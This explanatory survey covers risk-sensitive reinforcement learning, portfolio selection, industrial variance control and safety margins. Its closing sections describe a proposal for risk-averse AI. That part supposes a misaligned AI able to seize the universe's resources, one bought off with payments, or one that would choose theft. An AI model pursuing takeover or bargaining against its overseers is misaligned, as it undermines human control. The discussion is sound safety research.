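*Dynamic mean–variance portfolio selection with no-shorting constraints and unknown investment opportunity sets* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses this freedom to handle a ban on short selling (selling borrowed stock). Random holdings drawn from a Gaussian distribution will sometimes be negative. The simple formulas would no longer hold if the distribution were restricted to permitted holdings, so Li and colleagues apply the ban only to its mean. They prove that, with a suitable amount of randomness, the mean of the best random policy is exactly the best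 policy under the ban. Short sales that exist only on paper do no harm, but a physical robot trained this way could break its limits while it learned.

The investor also knows the form of the best policy. With one stock, the holding is an unknown number times (τ − x), so the agent has to learn only that number and the target τ. With ten stocks, it has to learn ten such numbers and the target. A neural network would have to learn the form itself from data.

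Finally, the investor knows something about covariances and trading costs. Covariances take far less time to estimate from prices than expected returns do, and the investor can subtract trading costs from each simulated gain before using any real money.

### Learning from simulated prices

Wang and Zhou add a bonus for randomness to the objective and prove that the best policy is then Gaussian. Its mean is the committed plan's holding, (ρ/σ)(τ − x), whatever the size of the bonus. Its variance shrinks as the end of the period approaches. The agent adjusts the target with the rule

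new τ = τ − α × (average final wealth in recent runs − z)

where z is the mean that the investor wants and α is a step size. If recent runs ended too high on average, τ falls and the agent takes less risk. This has the same purpose as the Lagrange multiplier on a mean cost, but it enforces an exact mean, not a limit.

Wang and Zhou tested their algorithm in 28 simulated markets, with expected returns between −50% and 50% and volatilities between 10% and 40%. Each run lasted a year with daily trading, and the goal was a mean gain of 40%. They compared the algorithm with the plug-in method, which estimates μ and σ from the latest 100 prices and inserts them into the formula for the best plan, and with DDPG, a standard deep learning algorithm for continuous actions. Their algorithm had a higher Sharpe ratio than the plug-in method in all 28 markets and a higher one than DDPG in 23.

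In the market with an expected return of 10% and a volatility of 10%, Wang and Zhou's method gained 32% on average, short of the goal. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.77, and the best possible there is about 0.95. The plug-in method gained 1% on average, and DDPG lost 5%. These markets followed exactly the price model from which Wang and Zhou derived the policy's form, so the comparison with DDPG mostly measures how much it helps to know the right form in advance.

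### Learning from real prices

Huang and colleagues tested their algorithm on the stocks of 300 S&P 500 companies, the first in alphabetical order among those with uninterrupted price records from 1990 to 2020. In each of 100 experiments, they drew ten of these stocks at random, trained on data up to 2000 and traded monthly until 2020, aiming for a return of 15% a year. The table shows the averages for their algorithm and four of the 13 alternatives. Maximum drawdown is the largest fall from a peak.

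| Method | Annual return | Volatility | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 12.2% | 23.2% | 0.53 | 62% |
| Equal amounts in each stock | 10.3% | 21.8% | 0.48 | 59% |
| Minimum variance | 8.9% | 18.3% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Single-period mean-variance, plug-in | 4.2% | 14.8% | 0.30 | 44% |
| Continuous-time mean-variance, plug-in | −6.8% | 122.3% | 0.08 | 83% |

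The learned policy had the highest average return and Sharpe ratio of all 14 methods, and it recovered from losses fastest, in 521 days on average. When Huang and colleagues charged a fee of 0.5% on every trade, the policy's return fell only to 11.8%, because it traded little. A competing method that turned over half its portfolio each month went from gaining 2.7% a year to losing 0.5%.

The continuous-time plug-in method uses the same theory as the learned policy, but it went bankrupt in 39 of the 100 experiments. Its positions reached 63 times its wealth. The learned policy's positions never exceeded 1.24 times its wealth, and it never went bankrupt.

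The results are weaker as evidence about limiting variance. The learned policy missed its goal for the mean, its volatility was higher than that of most alternatives, and its maximum drawdown was the third worst of the 14. Its Sharpe ratio was only slightly higher than the minimum-variance portfolio's, and several methods had higher ratios in the rising market of 2010–2020. The pool contained only companies that survived for 30 years, which inflates the results of every method that picks from it and makes the comparison with the index (4.1% a year) unfair. All 100 experiments cover the same two decades, so they show how the results depend on the choice of stocks but not how they depend on the period.

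In *A Bayesian oriented exploration and reinforcement learning in continuous-time mean-variance portfolio optimization*, Chen, Yu and Zhao (2026) tie the amount of randomness to the agent's uncertainty. The agent keeps a probability distribution for the Sharpe ratio, draws a value from a related distribution and invests as if that value were correct. The draws vary less as data accumulate.

They trained on S&P 500 stocks from 1990 to 2009 and tested on 2010 to 2024, using six baskets of ten stocks and a goal of 15% a year. The learned policy's mean return was 14.8%, with a standard deviation of 12.2%. Buying and holding the same baskets returned 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.2%. An investor could have matched the learned policy's mean by keeping about a fifth of the money in cash, with a standard deviation of about 14%, roughly two percentage points higher than the policy's. Over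 the 15 years, buying and holding multiplied the money by 19, and the learned policy multiplied it by 8. The test left out trading costs, and with six baskets and no standard errors, the two-point difference in standard deviation could be due to chance.

### Where the knowledge runs out

Expected returns are very hard to estimate. After n years of prices, the standard error of a stock's expected annual return is about σ/√n, where σ is the stock's annual volatility. If σ is 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points after 25 years and 1 point after 400 years. Checking prices more often doesn't help, because average growth over a period depends only on the first and last price. Variance is easier to estimate, and one year of daily prices gives a standard error of about 9% of its value.

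In Huang and colleagues' comparison of 14 methods, the minimum-variance portfolio, which uses estimated covariances and ignores expected returns, had the second-highest Sharpe ratio, 0.50. The single-period mean-variance portfolio, which uses estimates of both, had a ratio of 0.30.

Small errors do little harm to the committed plan. Chen and colleagues derive the Sharpe ratio that results when the true value is ρ but the investor acts as if it were M:

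(e^(ρMT) − 1) / √(e^(M²T) − 1)

where T is the length of the period in years. In the earlier example, where ρ = 0.5 and T = 1, the correct value gives a ratio of 0.53. Acting on M = 1, double the truth, still gives 0.49, but M = 2 gives 0.23 and a negative M gives a loss on average. With only 100 days of prices, the standard error of ρ is about 1.6, so errors of this size are normal. Both Wang and Zhou and Chen and colleagues gave their plug-in competitor a window of 100 days, which goes a long way towards explaining its failures.

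Huang and colleagues argue that their algorithm avoids the problem by learning the policy without estimating the market. But for a single stock it has to learn (μ − r)/σ², which depends on the expected return μ, and using a different algorithm doesn't increase the information about μ in the prices. Part of the algorithm's advantage may come from avoiding large errors by staying close to a sensible starting portfolio. Its monthly turnover was 5.7% and its total position averaged 102% of wealth, almost the same as for equal amounts in each stock (5.8% and 100%).

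The theoretical guarantees also assume that the market stays the same. Huang and colleagues prove that the total shortfall in Sharpe ratio over N training runs grows roughly in proportion to √N, so the average shortfall per run shrinks towards zero. The proof requires constant expected returns and volatilities. It also requires a supply of new runs, which no real market offers. *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection Reinforcement Learning Problems for a Markov Regime-Switching System* (2026) lets the market switch between regimes, but leaves open whether its algorithm always finds the best policy.

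Real prices can also jump, which the model behind these formulas excludes. But even when prices follow the model perfectly, the committed plan can produce a heavy tail because it raises its stakes after losses. In one of Chen and colleagues' simulated markets, with an expected return of 30% and a volatility of 10%, the learned policy's average Sharpe ratio was 476. According to their own formula, the highest achievable ratio there is about 50. The measured ratio was too high because the sample contained too few of the rare runs with enormous losses, which account for most of the true variance.

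## What does knowledge from process control add?

Engineers have been limiting variance in factories since the 1960s. An engineer can experiment on a plant and measure how it responds, whereas a small investor learns nothing new about the market by trading.

### Why a steadier process earns more

A paper mill's customer tests each batch and accepts it only if no more than a certain fraction falls outside agreed limits. Because the process fluctuates, the mill has to aim for a point inside those limits. If it reduces the fluctuations, it can move its target closer to the limit with the same chance of acceptance, and so use less raw material or energy, or produce more. Åström (1975) uses this example in *Stochastic Control Theory and Some of Its Industrial Applications* to explain why variance matters. *Papermaking Adaptive Control* gives the same reason for controlling the weight and moisture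 of paper.

Suppose a customer wants paper that weighs at least 80 grams per square metre, but accepts 2.3% of sheets falling below that. If the weights are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 2 grams, the mill must aim for a mean of 84 grams. If better control halves the standard deviation, the mill can aim for 82, which saves 2.4% of the material.

The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) sums up the rule as "Narrow the variance, shift the target". The surplus above the limit is called product giveaway. It costs the plant the surplus's net selling price if the plant could have sold it, or its production cost if the plant can't sell any more. The plant can therefore work out what variance costs, while the designer of a learning agent often has to guess a penalty weight for it.

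### Minimum-variance control

Let y be the deviation of a process from its target, and suppose it follows

y(t + 1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t + 1) + c·e(t)

where u is the controller's adjustment, a, b and c are known numbers, and e is a random disturbance with a mean of zero that is independent from step to step. At time t, the controller can cancel everything on the right except e(t + 1), which hasn't happened yet. Åström's minimum-variance rule does this:

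u(t) = −y(t) × (a + c)/b

The next deviation is then e(t + 1) alone, and no controller can make its variance smaller.

With a = 0.9, b = 1, c = 0 and disturbances of variance 1, the deviation has a variance of 5.26 without control and 1 under the minimum-variance rule. A delay raises this minimum. If an adjustment takes two steps to reach the process instead of one, the controller cannot cancel the last two disturbances. The older one has shrunk to 0.9 of its size, so the lowest possible variance is 1 + 0.9² = 1.81.

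*Computer Control of a Paper Machine* (Åström, 1967) describes an early test of linear control theory on an industrial machine. By 1975, engineers had also applied minimum-variance control to indoor climate, supertanker autopilots and a pilot distillation column. Åström reports that models from plant experiments predicted the results very accurately. He also says many process engineers thought simple PID controllers were good enough for 60–70% of industrial problems. He thought more complex control was most justified for important quality variables, where smaller fluctuations are valuable.

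### Caution can stop a controller from learning

If a and b are unknown, the controller can estimate them while it runs. The simplest approach treats the estimates â and b̂ as exact. With c = 0, this gives

u = −y × â/b̂

A cautious controller instead minimises the expected squared deviation at the next step, taking the uncertainty about b into account. If the errors in the two estimates are uncorrelated, its rule is

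u = −y × âb̂/(b̂² + p)

where p is the variance of the error in b̂. With â = 0.9, b̂ = 0.5 and p = 0.75, the first controller responds to a deviation of 1 with an adjustment of −1.8, and the cautious one with −0.45.

Both rules can fail when b̂ is close to zero. The first controller makes enormous adjustments. The cautious controller makes adjustments so small that the data contain little information about b, and the estimate can become even worse. The controller may then do almost nothing for long periods, which Åström calls the turn-off effect.

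A dual controller avoids both problems in simulations because it accounts for how an adjustment now can improve later estimates. In 1975, however, engineers could compute the best dual controller only for processes with one or two unknown parameters. The turn-off effect matters for safe exploration because an agent that limits its risk one step at a time may never learn what it needs to reduce its risk over the whole run.

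### Harris's index

In 1989, Thomas Harris showed how to estimate the lowest achievable variance of a running process from its ordinary operating records. Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, explain the method. It starts by fitting a time-series model to the recorded deviations, which expresses each deviation as a weighted sum of disturbances:

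y(t) = e(t) + ψ₁e(t − 1) + ψ₂e(t − 2) + …

If an adjustment takes d steps to affect the process, no feedback controller can change the first d terms. The lowest possible variance is therefore

(1 + ψ₁² + … + ψ²_{d−1}) × (variance of e)

Harris's index divides the actual variance by this minimum. In the example with a two-step delay, the index for the uncontrolled process is 5.26/1.81, or about 2.9, so control could remove up to 66% of the variance. If the index is 1 and the product still varies too much, a new controller of the same kind won't help. The engineers then have to shorten the delay or reduce the disturbances.

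The method needs no experiment and no model of how the process responds, but *Control System Performance Monitoring*, by Dumont, Kammer and colleagues, also points out that it needs the delay. The minimum can also be an unrealistic goal. Harris and Seppala warn that a controller that reaches it may have to make unacceptably large adjustments and may be sensitive to errors in the model.

In 1999, Horch and Isaksson proposed an alternative that compares the process with one whose controller lets deviations die away gradually. In the example, the benchmark variance rises from 1.81 to 2.08 if half of the remaining deviation disappears at each step.

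### The variance of the output and the variance of the cost

Minimum-variance control limits the variance of y at each step, not the variance of the cumulative cost over a run. If the cost of each step is y², the expected cost is the variance of y plus the square of its average offset from the target. A controller that minimises the variance of y around its target therefore minimises the mean cumulative cost. Like an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, it ignores the variance of that cumulative cost.

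The variance of the total cost, like that of a total reward, also depends on how the steps of a run are correlated. Suppose two processes both have Gaussian deviations with a variance of 1, and so a mean total cost of 100 over 100 steps. The variance of the total is 200 for the process whose deviations are independent from step to step, but about 1,800 for the one where each deviation has a correlation of 0.9 with the next, because a bad step is usually followed by more bad steps.

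### The linear quadratic regulator

The linear quadratic regulator, or LQR, is a standard method for controlling systems with several variables. It also charges for the controller's effort, which discourages very large adjustments. With one variable, the state x changes according to

x(t + 1) = a·x(t) + b·u(t) + w(t)

where w is a random disturbance, and each step costs qx² + ru². The controller is u = Kx, so on average each step multiplies the state by f = a + bK. The system is stable if f lies between −1 and 1. From a starting state x, the mean of the discounted cumulative cost C is

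E[C] = Px² + γPσ²/(1 − γ), where P = (q + rK²)/(1 − γf²)

and σ² is the variance of w. The number P measures how expensive a deviation is, including its later effects. The ordinary LQR chooses K to minimise this mean.

Teng, Wang and Gao (2026), in *Exact Variance of Random Return in Distributional LQR*, derive an exact formula for the variance of C. The idea is to follow how each disturbance changes the expected future cost. Suppose the controller predicts that the next state will be s, and a disturbance w moves it to s + w. The expected future cost changes from Ps² to P(s + w)², apart from a constant, which is an increase of

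Pw² + 2Psw

The first part is the cost of the disturbance itself. The second depends on where the system was already heading. If it was going to miss the target on one side, a push further to that side raises the cost, while a push back towards the target lowers it.

If the disturbances are symmetric around zero, the two parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add. For Gaussian disturbances and one variable, the result is

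V = 2γ²P²σ⁴/(1 − γ²) + 4γ²P²σ²Z

where Z is the expected sum of the squared predictions s², with each later term multiplied by another factor of γ². The factor γ² appears for the same reason as in the direct recursion for the variance of a return.

Changing the controller can affect the two terms differently. In the following example, a, b, q, r and σ² are all 1, γ is 0.9 and the starting state is 5. The first controller is the ordinary LQR solution, and the second reacts more strongly.

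| K | Mean cost | Variance from disturbances alone | Variance from disturbances combined with predicted deviations | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.59 | 54.0 | 21.5 | 46.6 | 68.1 |
| −0.75 | 56.3 | 23.4 | 17.1 | 40.5 |

The stronger controller has a higher adjustment cost, so the mean cost rises by 4% and the first term rises slightly. But it returns the system to the target sooner, so fewer disturbances arrive while the system is far from the target. The second term falls by 63%, and the total variance falls by 41%.

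### How much the disturbances matter

If the disturbances aren't Gaussian, 2σ⁴ in the first term becomes E[w⁴] − σ⁴, so the designer must know the average fourth power of the disturbances as well as their variance. With several variables, the exact formula needs a more detailed version of this average. Teng and colleagues therefore also prove an upper bound that requires only the average fourth power of the disturbance's overall size.

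They tested the bound on an idealised three-variable model of data-centre cooling. The table compares this bound with simulated variances and a bound from 2025.

| Disturbances | Simulated variance | New bound, relative to simulation | Earlier bound, relative to simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 502 | 1.13 | 129 |
| Gaussian | 1,169 | 1.08 | 77 |
| Student's t | 2,532 | 1.05 | 55 |
| Laplace | 2,842 | 1.06 | 54 |

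The earlier bound would make almost any variance cap look impossible to meet. The new bound is close enough to be useful, although it rose to 2.46 times the simulated variance for a controller that enlarges some deviations before reducing them. The earlier bound doesn't apply to that controller.

All four kinds of disturbance have the same variances, so they lead to the same mean cost. But the variance of the cost is almost six times as high with Laplace disturbances, which have heavy tails, as with uniform ones. A designer who assumed the disturbances were Gaussian when they were Laplace would underestimate the variance of the cost by more than half.

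### Lowering the variance without losing stability

Teng and colleagues then look for the controller that minimises E[C] + αV, where α is the weight on variance. The objective isn't convex, even with a formula for V, so they use gradient descent.

Doing this with a discounted cost is dangerous because the cost can be finite even when the controller is unstable. With γ = 0.8, for example, if a deviation grows by 10% at every step, its square grows by 21%, but the 20% discount more than offsets that growth. Gradient descent could therefore move to a controller that lets the vehicle or machine drift further and further from its target.

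To prevent this, they add a barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the controller approaches instability. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from the ordinary LQR controller, which is stable in their tests.
2. Calculate the gradient of the objective plus the barrier.
3. Try a step in the direction that lowers this sum. If it doesn't fall by enough, shrink the step and try again.
4. Repeat until the gradient is almost zero.

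Since the sum never rises, the controller can't cross the barrier, and every controller the algorithm produces is stable. Teng and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point of the sum, which may not be the best controller. In a sensitivity test, a small barrier changed the mean-variance objective by less than one part in a billion.

The algorithm considers only controllers of the form u = Kx, which depend on the current state but not on the accumulated cost. As in other tasks with a variance limit, a controller that also used the accumulated cost might do better.

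### The steering example

Teng and colleagues applied the method to a simple model of vehicle steering, in which the controller corrects the vehicle's sideways position and heading. Raising α from 0 to 0.2 cut the variance of the cumulative cost from about 630 to 220. Based on their objective values, the mean cost rose from 143 to about 185, a 29% increase.

Further reductions in variance were smaller and raised the mean cost more. From the same objective values, we can estimate that at α = 5 the variance was still about 150, while the mean cost had reached roughly 250.

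The first step reduced the standard deviation by only about 10, from 25 to 15, while raising the mean by 42. This change lowers a limit of the form "mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation" only if the multiple is above 4. Under Cantelli's inequality, that corresponds to a permitted probability of exceeding the limit below about 6%. A designer who wanted to control the worst tenth of runs would get a better guarantee from the ordinary LQR.

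The cumulative cost also combines errors that may matter separately. As α rose, large sideways deviations became less common, but large heading errors were rarest at a moderate α and became more common beyond it. A low variance of the total cost therefore didn't minimise every physical risk.

In the same example, controllers based on an exponential criterion had a higher mean for the same variance.

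### Safety margins for batch processes

The linear theory suits a plant that runs steadily around one operating point. But a batch process, such as growing algae in a tank, starts from raw materials, passes through very different conditions and ends after a fixed time. Its response is often nonlinear. Each real batch also takes time and money, so an agent usually has to learn in simulation. It may then learn a policy that exploits errors in the simulator and breaks safety limits in the real plant.

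In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state as a mean and a variance. The variance covers both random variation in the process being controlled and uncertainty about how it behaves, so it is larger for conditions unlike those in the data.

The method uses this variance twice. First, it subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is uncertain, which keeps the policy in conditions that the data cover well. Second, it tightens each limit by a margin. If a quantity must stay below ℓ, the agent must keep its predicted mean below

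ℓ − ξσ√(1/ε − 1)

where σ is the predicted standard deviation, ε is the permitted probability of breaking that limit and ξ is a number between 0 and 1. With ξ = 1, this is the margin from Cantelli's inequality.

Mowbray and colleagues permit a total violation probability of 0.1% and divide it equally among three limits, so each has a probability of about 0.033% and a full margin of 55 standard deviations. Because this margin is so large, they train policies with several values of ξ for each limit, simulate how often each policy breaks the limits, and use the results to choose the next values to try, balancing reward against the required safety. Once ξ is below 1, the simulations provide the evidence for safety instead of the inequality.

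### Two algae experiments

Mowbray and colleagues tested the method on a simulated process in which microalgae produce lutein, a pigment. Once a day for six days, the agent sets the light intensity and the inflow of nitrate, a nutrient. Limits apply to the amount of algae, the remaining nitrate and the ratio of lutein to algae. The researchers trained the Gaussian process on 32 simulated batches, then tested the policy on the original equations with 5% uncertainty in several parameters.

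| Method | Runs within all limits | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with margins | 100% | 15.2 |
| Plan fixed in advance | 5–7% | 16.6–16.7 |
| Model predictive control | 15% | 11.6 |

The learned policy scored about 8% less than the fixed plans, which went too close to the limits to absorb random variation. Model predictive control recalculates its plan at every step, but here it often found no plan that met the limits. Neither alternative took uncertainty into account, so the comparison shows the value of leaving a margin more than that of reinforcement learning. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced versions of predictive control also allow for uncertainty.

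The learned policy broke no limits in 500 runs. At 95% confidence, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%, six times the permitted 0.1%. Confirming the target at the same confidence would take about 3,000 runs without a violation.

In *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues set the margin without using variance. For each state and action, their agent learns the expected future reward and the worst future violation in the run. It needs to predict future violations because an action can make one unavoidable, just as a car can go too fast to stop before it reaches a wall. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those whose predicted worst violation, plus a margin, stays within the limit.

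To find the margin, they simulate many runs and compute the 99th percentile of the violation values. A root-finding method then adjusts the margin until that percentile equals the limit. This avoids the large multiples of the standard deviation that Cantelli's inequality requires, but estimating the percentile takes enough simulated runs to include rare violations.

Their example is a simulated ten-day batch of cyanobacteria that produce the blue pigment phycocyanin. The agent must keep nitrate below 800 milligrams per litre and the pigment below 11 milligrams per gram of biomass. Adding margins cut the reported probability of a violation from 82% to 1% and lowered the final pigment concentration by only 2%, from 0.169 to 0.166. Model predictive control reached 0.168 but broke the limits in 53% of runs, again because it planned for average behaviour.

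In both simulated experiments, adding margins removed nearly all the violations and reduced output only slightly. This was possible because the policies without margins ran right at the limits, where even slight random variation could cause a violation.

### What each result assumes

| Result | Process | Disturbances | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-variance control | Linear | Finite variance, with a known pattern over time | Known, or estimated from experiments |
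| Harris's index | Linear, with a linear controller | Finite variance, with a steady pattern while the data are recorded | Only the delay |
| Exact variance of the LQR's cost | Linear, with a stable linear controller and a quadratic cost | Independent and symmetric, with known variance and fourth moments | Known |
| Mowbray and colleagues' margins | Can be nonlinear | Finite variance for the full margin; after tuning, the variation in the simulations | A simulator with realistic uncertainty |
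| Pan and colleagues' margins | Can be nonlinear | The variation in the simulations | A simulator with realistic uncertainty |

Åström considers linearity reasonable for a plant in steady operation, because the controller keeps the process close to one point, where a straight line is a good approximation. Minimum-variance control also requires that the disturbances can be cancelled without ever larger adjustments. Otherwise, the lowest variance that a stable controller can reach is higher than the simple formula gives.

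The assumptions about disturbances are harder to check. Åström found that random models usually describe disturbances well if the models allow for slow drift, but real plants also have occasional large disturbances. These would raise the fourth moment of the disturbances, and with it the variance of the LQR's cumulative cost, more than they would raise the variance of the disturbances.

He also says that obtaining a model is often the main difficulty in practice, since plant experiments take time and skilled staff. For a learned batch policy, the model must include the range of starting conditions. Mowbray and colleagues warn that their policy would probably perform worse if a batch began in a state unlike those it was trained on, even if the rest of the simulator were accurate.

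## How much mean is worth giving up for less variance?

In the steering example, the first reduction in variance was about 65% and raised the mean cost by 29%. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how often the controller will run and on what happens after a very bad run.

### Many runs or one

Suppose a risky policy earns $10 a run on average, with a standard deviation of $50, and a safe policy always earns $8. If the risky policy's earnings are Gaussian, it earns less than the safe one in 48% of runs. Over n independent runs, the standard deviation of its average is $50/√n, which is $5 after 100 runs and $0.50 after 10,000. By then its $2 advantage in mean earnings is four standard deviations, and the chance that it has earned less in total than the safe policy is about 1 in 30,000.

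If σ is the standard deviation of one run and m is the advantage in the mean, the accumulated advantage reaches z standard deviations after (zσ/m)² runs. Here, reaching two standard deviations takes 2,500 runs, and it would take 10,000 if the advantage were half as large.

An operator who runs a policy thousands of times for small stakes can therefore rely on a mean constraint and mostly ignore variance. Someone who runs it once cannot count on good and bad outcomes averaging out. A clinic that applies a treatment policy to 10,000 patients sees a steady average, but each patient goes through the policy only once.

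The operator also has to survive until the later runs. The average settles down, but the total spreads out, and after 10,000 runs its standard deviation is $5,000. Suppose the operator starts with reserves R and must stop for good once losses use them up. If the runs are independent and Gaussian with mean J and variance V, the probability that this ever happens is at most

e^(−2JR/V)

For the risky policy, this bound is 45% with reserves of $100 and 0.03% with $1,000. It doesn't depend on the number of runs, because most of the danger comes early, before the gains have built up. An operator with small reserves therefore has a reason to accept a lower mean for less variance, even with a million runs planned.

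### Shared causes

The √n rule requires independent runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.1, the standard deviation of the risky policy's average can't fall below about $16, and even a million runs give no more protection than ten independent ones. The $2 advantage is then only an eighth of a standard deviation, so the risky policy has about a 45% chance of ending up behind.

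On Petrik's farm, resistant pests were a shared cause of this kind. The errors of a trained neural network are another, because every copy of the network has them. If a fleet of robots running the same network meets an unfamiliar road marking on the same day, they may all fail.

Tests can easily miss this part of the variance. If every test run takes place in one simulator or one season, the shared factor never changes, and the sample variance measures only the remaining (1 − ρ)σ². An operator who relies on averaging needs data from several seasons, sites or simulators to estimate ρ.

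### Why a penalty can't replace a limit

A designer who does care about variance can cap it or penalise it. These aren't interchangeable: in the one-step task, no penalty weight selects the mixture of the safe action a and the risky action b that is best under a cap of 1/2. If the agent picks b with probability p, its penalised score is

kp² + (1 − 2k)p

The coefficient of p² is positive for every positive k, so the score is a convex function of p, and no mixture scores higher than the better of the two endpoints.

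Penalizing mean cost works better. With the right penalty on the courier robot's collisions, the best mixture at least tied with the others, and an algorithm that alternated between hasty and careful shifts met the cost limit on average. Alternating fails when the limit is on variance. Suppose that at k = 1, where a and b tie, a learning algorithm spends half its time on each. The two policies' variances average 1/2, which seems to meet the limit, but the variance across all runs is 3/4 because mixing policies adds variance.

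This happens because the set of achievable means and variances is not convex. A designer can still try many values of k and keep the best policy that meets the cap, but in this task that policy has a mean of 0, compared with the 0.29 that randomising allows. A penalty makes more sense when variance has a known monetary cost, as it does for a paper mill that gives away surplus material, and a cap when a customer or regulator has fixed the requirement.

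### Where a penalty weight can come from

Exponential utility offers a way to derive k. The agent values a total reward of W at −e^(−αW), where α, the risk coefficient, is positive. More reward is always better, but each extra unit adds less than the one before. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent considers just as good:

CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αW)]

If W is Gaussian, E[e^(−αW)] equals e^(−αJ + α²V/2), and the certainty equivalent is exactly J − (α/2)V. The right penalty weight is then k = α/2. For other distributions, the formula continues:

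CE = J − (α/2)V + (α²/6)M₃ − …

where M₃ is the average cube of the distance from the mean. This term is positive when the surprises are mostly large gains and negative when they are mostly large losses, so exponential utility distinguishes good surprises from bad ones, which variance doesn't. The later terms matter little if α times the spread of W is small.

A designer can estimate α by finding the largest x for which an even chance of winning x or losing half of x is still acceptable. This x is close to 1/α, so if it is $100, α is about 0.01 and k is about 0.005.

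Limited reserves give another route. Suppose each run is independent and has a certainty equivalent of at least zero, so that E[e^(−αX)] is at most 1 for its result X. Then the quantity e^(−α × total so far) starts at 1 and never rises on average. When losses reach R, it is at least e^(αR), so the probability that they ever do is at most e^(−αR). Actuaries call this Lundberg's inequality. To keep that probability below ε, the designer sets

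α = ln(1/ε)/R

With reserves of $1,000 and a permitted probability of 1%, α is 0.0046 and k is 0.0023. The policy that earns $10 with a standard deviation of $50 then scores 10 − 0.0023 × 2,500, or about 4.2, so it is acceptable. With reserves of $500, k doubles and the score falls to −1.5, so the operator should turn the policy down.

### Planning and learning with exponential utility

Exponential utility also avoids most of the computational trouble that variance causes. The exponential of a sum is a product, so reward already earned multiplies the value of every remaining option by the same positive number. It can't change which option is best. As Mannor and Tsitsiklis note, the agent therefore needs no augmented state and can plan with a modified Bellman equation:

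C(s) = max over a of −(1/α) ln E[e^(−α(r + C(s′)))]

C(s) is the best certainty equivalent from state s. The equation is the ordinary one with a certainty equivalent in place of the average. In the two-stage task, the agent takes the second reward whatever happened in the first stage, and its original plan is still optimal halfway through. With discounting, the coefficient for later rewards is multiplied by γ at each step, so the policy must also depend on time.

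Learning from experience is harder because exponentials quickly become too large or too small for a computer to handle. With a return of 500 and a coefficient of 1, the quantity to learn is around 10^−217 for a risk-averse agent and 10^217 for a risk-seeking one. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) trains a network to output the exponent instead. It also rescales and clips the updates, which still contain exponentials. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, this method learned the best policy for all four coefficients tested, while learning the exponential itself worked for only one.

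Granados and Pacheco then tested the algorithm on three simulated robots, adding random noise to the reward in part of each track. The robots learned to stay out of the noisy area and earned about as much as those trained with Zhang, Liu and Whiteson's per-step variance method, and more on the four-legged Ant. The noise averaged zero, and the robots could earn reward by running in either direction, so they could avoid the noisy area without giving up any mean reward. The tests therefore show that the agent can detect risk, but they don't measure how much mean reward it would give up to avoid it. Granados and Pacheco acknowledge that designers must still tune the coefficient for each task and that the updates may remain unstable in some settings.

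### A proposal to make AI systems risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies exponential utility to the resources an AI system controls, such as money and computing power. It recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse about these resources. Its forum version distinguishes this from risk-averse reinforcement learning, which concerns the return used in training.

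The aim is to protect against a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend. Suppose such an AI has a 50% chance of seizing all the universe's resources. If it is risk-neutral, only an offer of more than half of those resources would persuade it to cooperate. With the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is its wealth in dollars, a modest payment is enough. Utility can't exceed 1, so a 50% chance of taking over is worth at most 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will pay it as promised, about $394 makes cooperation better. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is roughly 10 cents a day.

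More generally, if p is the AI's estimate of the probability of payment and q its estimate of the probability of a successful takeover, the payment must be at least

(1/α) ln(p/(p − q))

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.5, this is $81. If q is as large as p, no payment is enough.

The same agent values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it takes a sure $40 instead. The mean-variance formula gives almost the same answer, 50 − 0.005 × 2,500 = $37.50. At larger stakes, the two diverge. For an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is $69, but the mean-variance score is −$750. An agent that maximised this score would turn down the gamble even if it were free, although it can't lose money. A variance cap below 250,000 would also rule the gamble out. Exponential utility sets no such limit, and an agent that maximises it always prefers more money to less.

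### Choosing the coefficient

If the risk-aversion coefficient α is too high, the AI can prefer petty theft to honest work. Forethought compares a 51% chance of earning $394 honestly with a 99% chance of stealing $10. The AI works honestly at α = 0.01, but would steal if α were above about 0.07. A much lower coefficient can still be safe. At α = 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the payment needed in the takeover example rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought argues that this could still be affordable for a very capable system.

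Exponential utility has constant absolute risk aversion, which means the agent's wealth doesn't affect which gambles it accepts. Forethought favors exponential utility partly because the AI doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, and trainers can identify the correct choice without knowing what the AI already owns.

It also means that repetition doesn't make the agent less cautious. The certainty equivalent of n independent copies of a gamble is n times that of one. If the agent is offered a choice between $40 and the coin flip 1,000 times, it takes the $40 every time, for a total of $40,000. The flips would bring in $50,000 on average, with less than a one-in-a-billion chance of bringing in under $40,000. An operator of many small runs would consider that a very bad deal. Forethought agrees that such preferences seem unwise to people, but it counts the consistency as an advantage, because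 many copies of the AI would have no reason to agree to gamble together.

The AI need not be so cautious with a user's money. If the AI is paid a fixed bonus, with a chance of receiving it that rises in proportion to the user's profit, the AI does best by maximising the user's average profit. Forethought proposes a similar arrangement for training, in which each unit of reward adds the same amount to the AI's utility. If each unit adds 0.1, the first is worth a payment of $10.54, the second $11.78 and the ninth $69.31. Maximising the mean return then also maximises the expected utility of the AI's pay, so the AI can learn ordinary skills and risk aversion together.

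### Objections to the proposal

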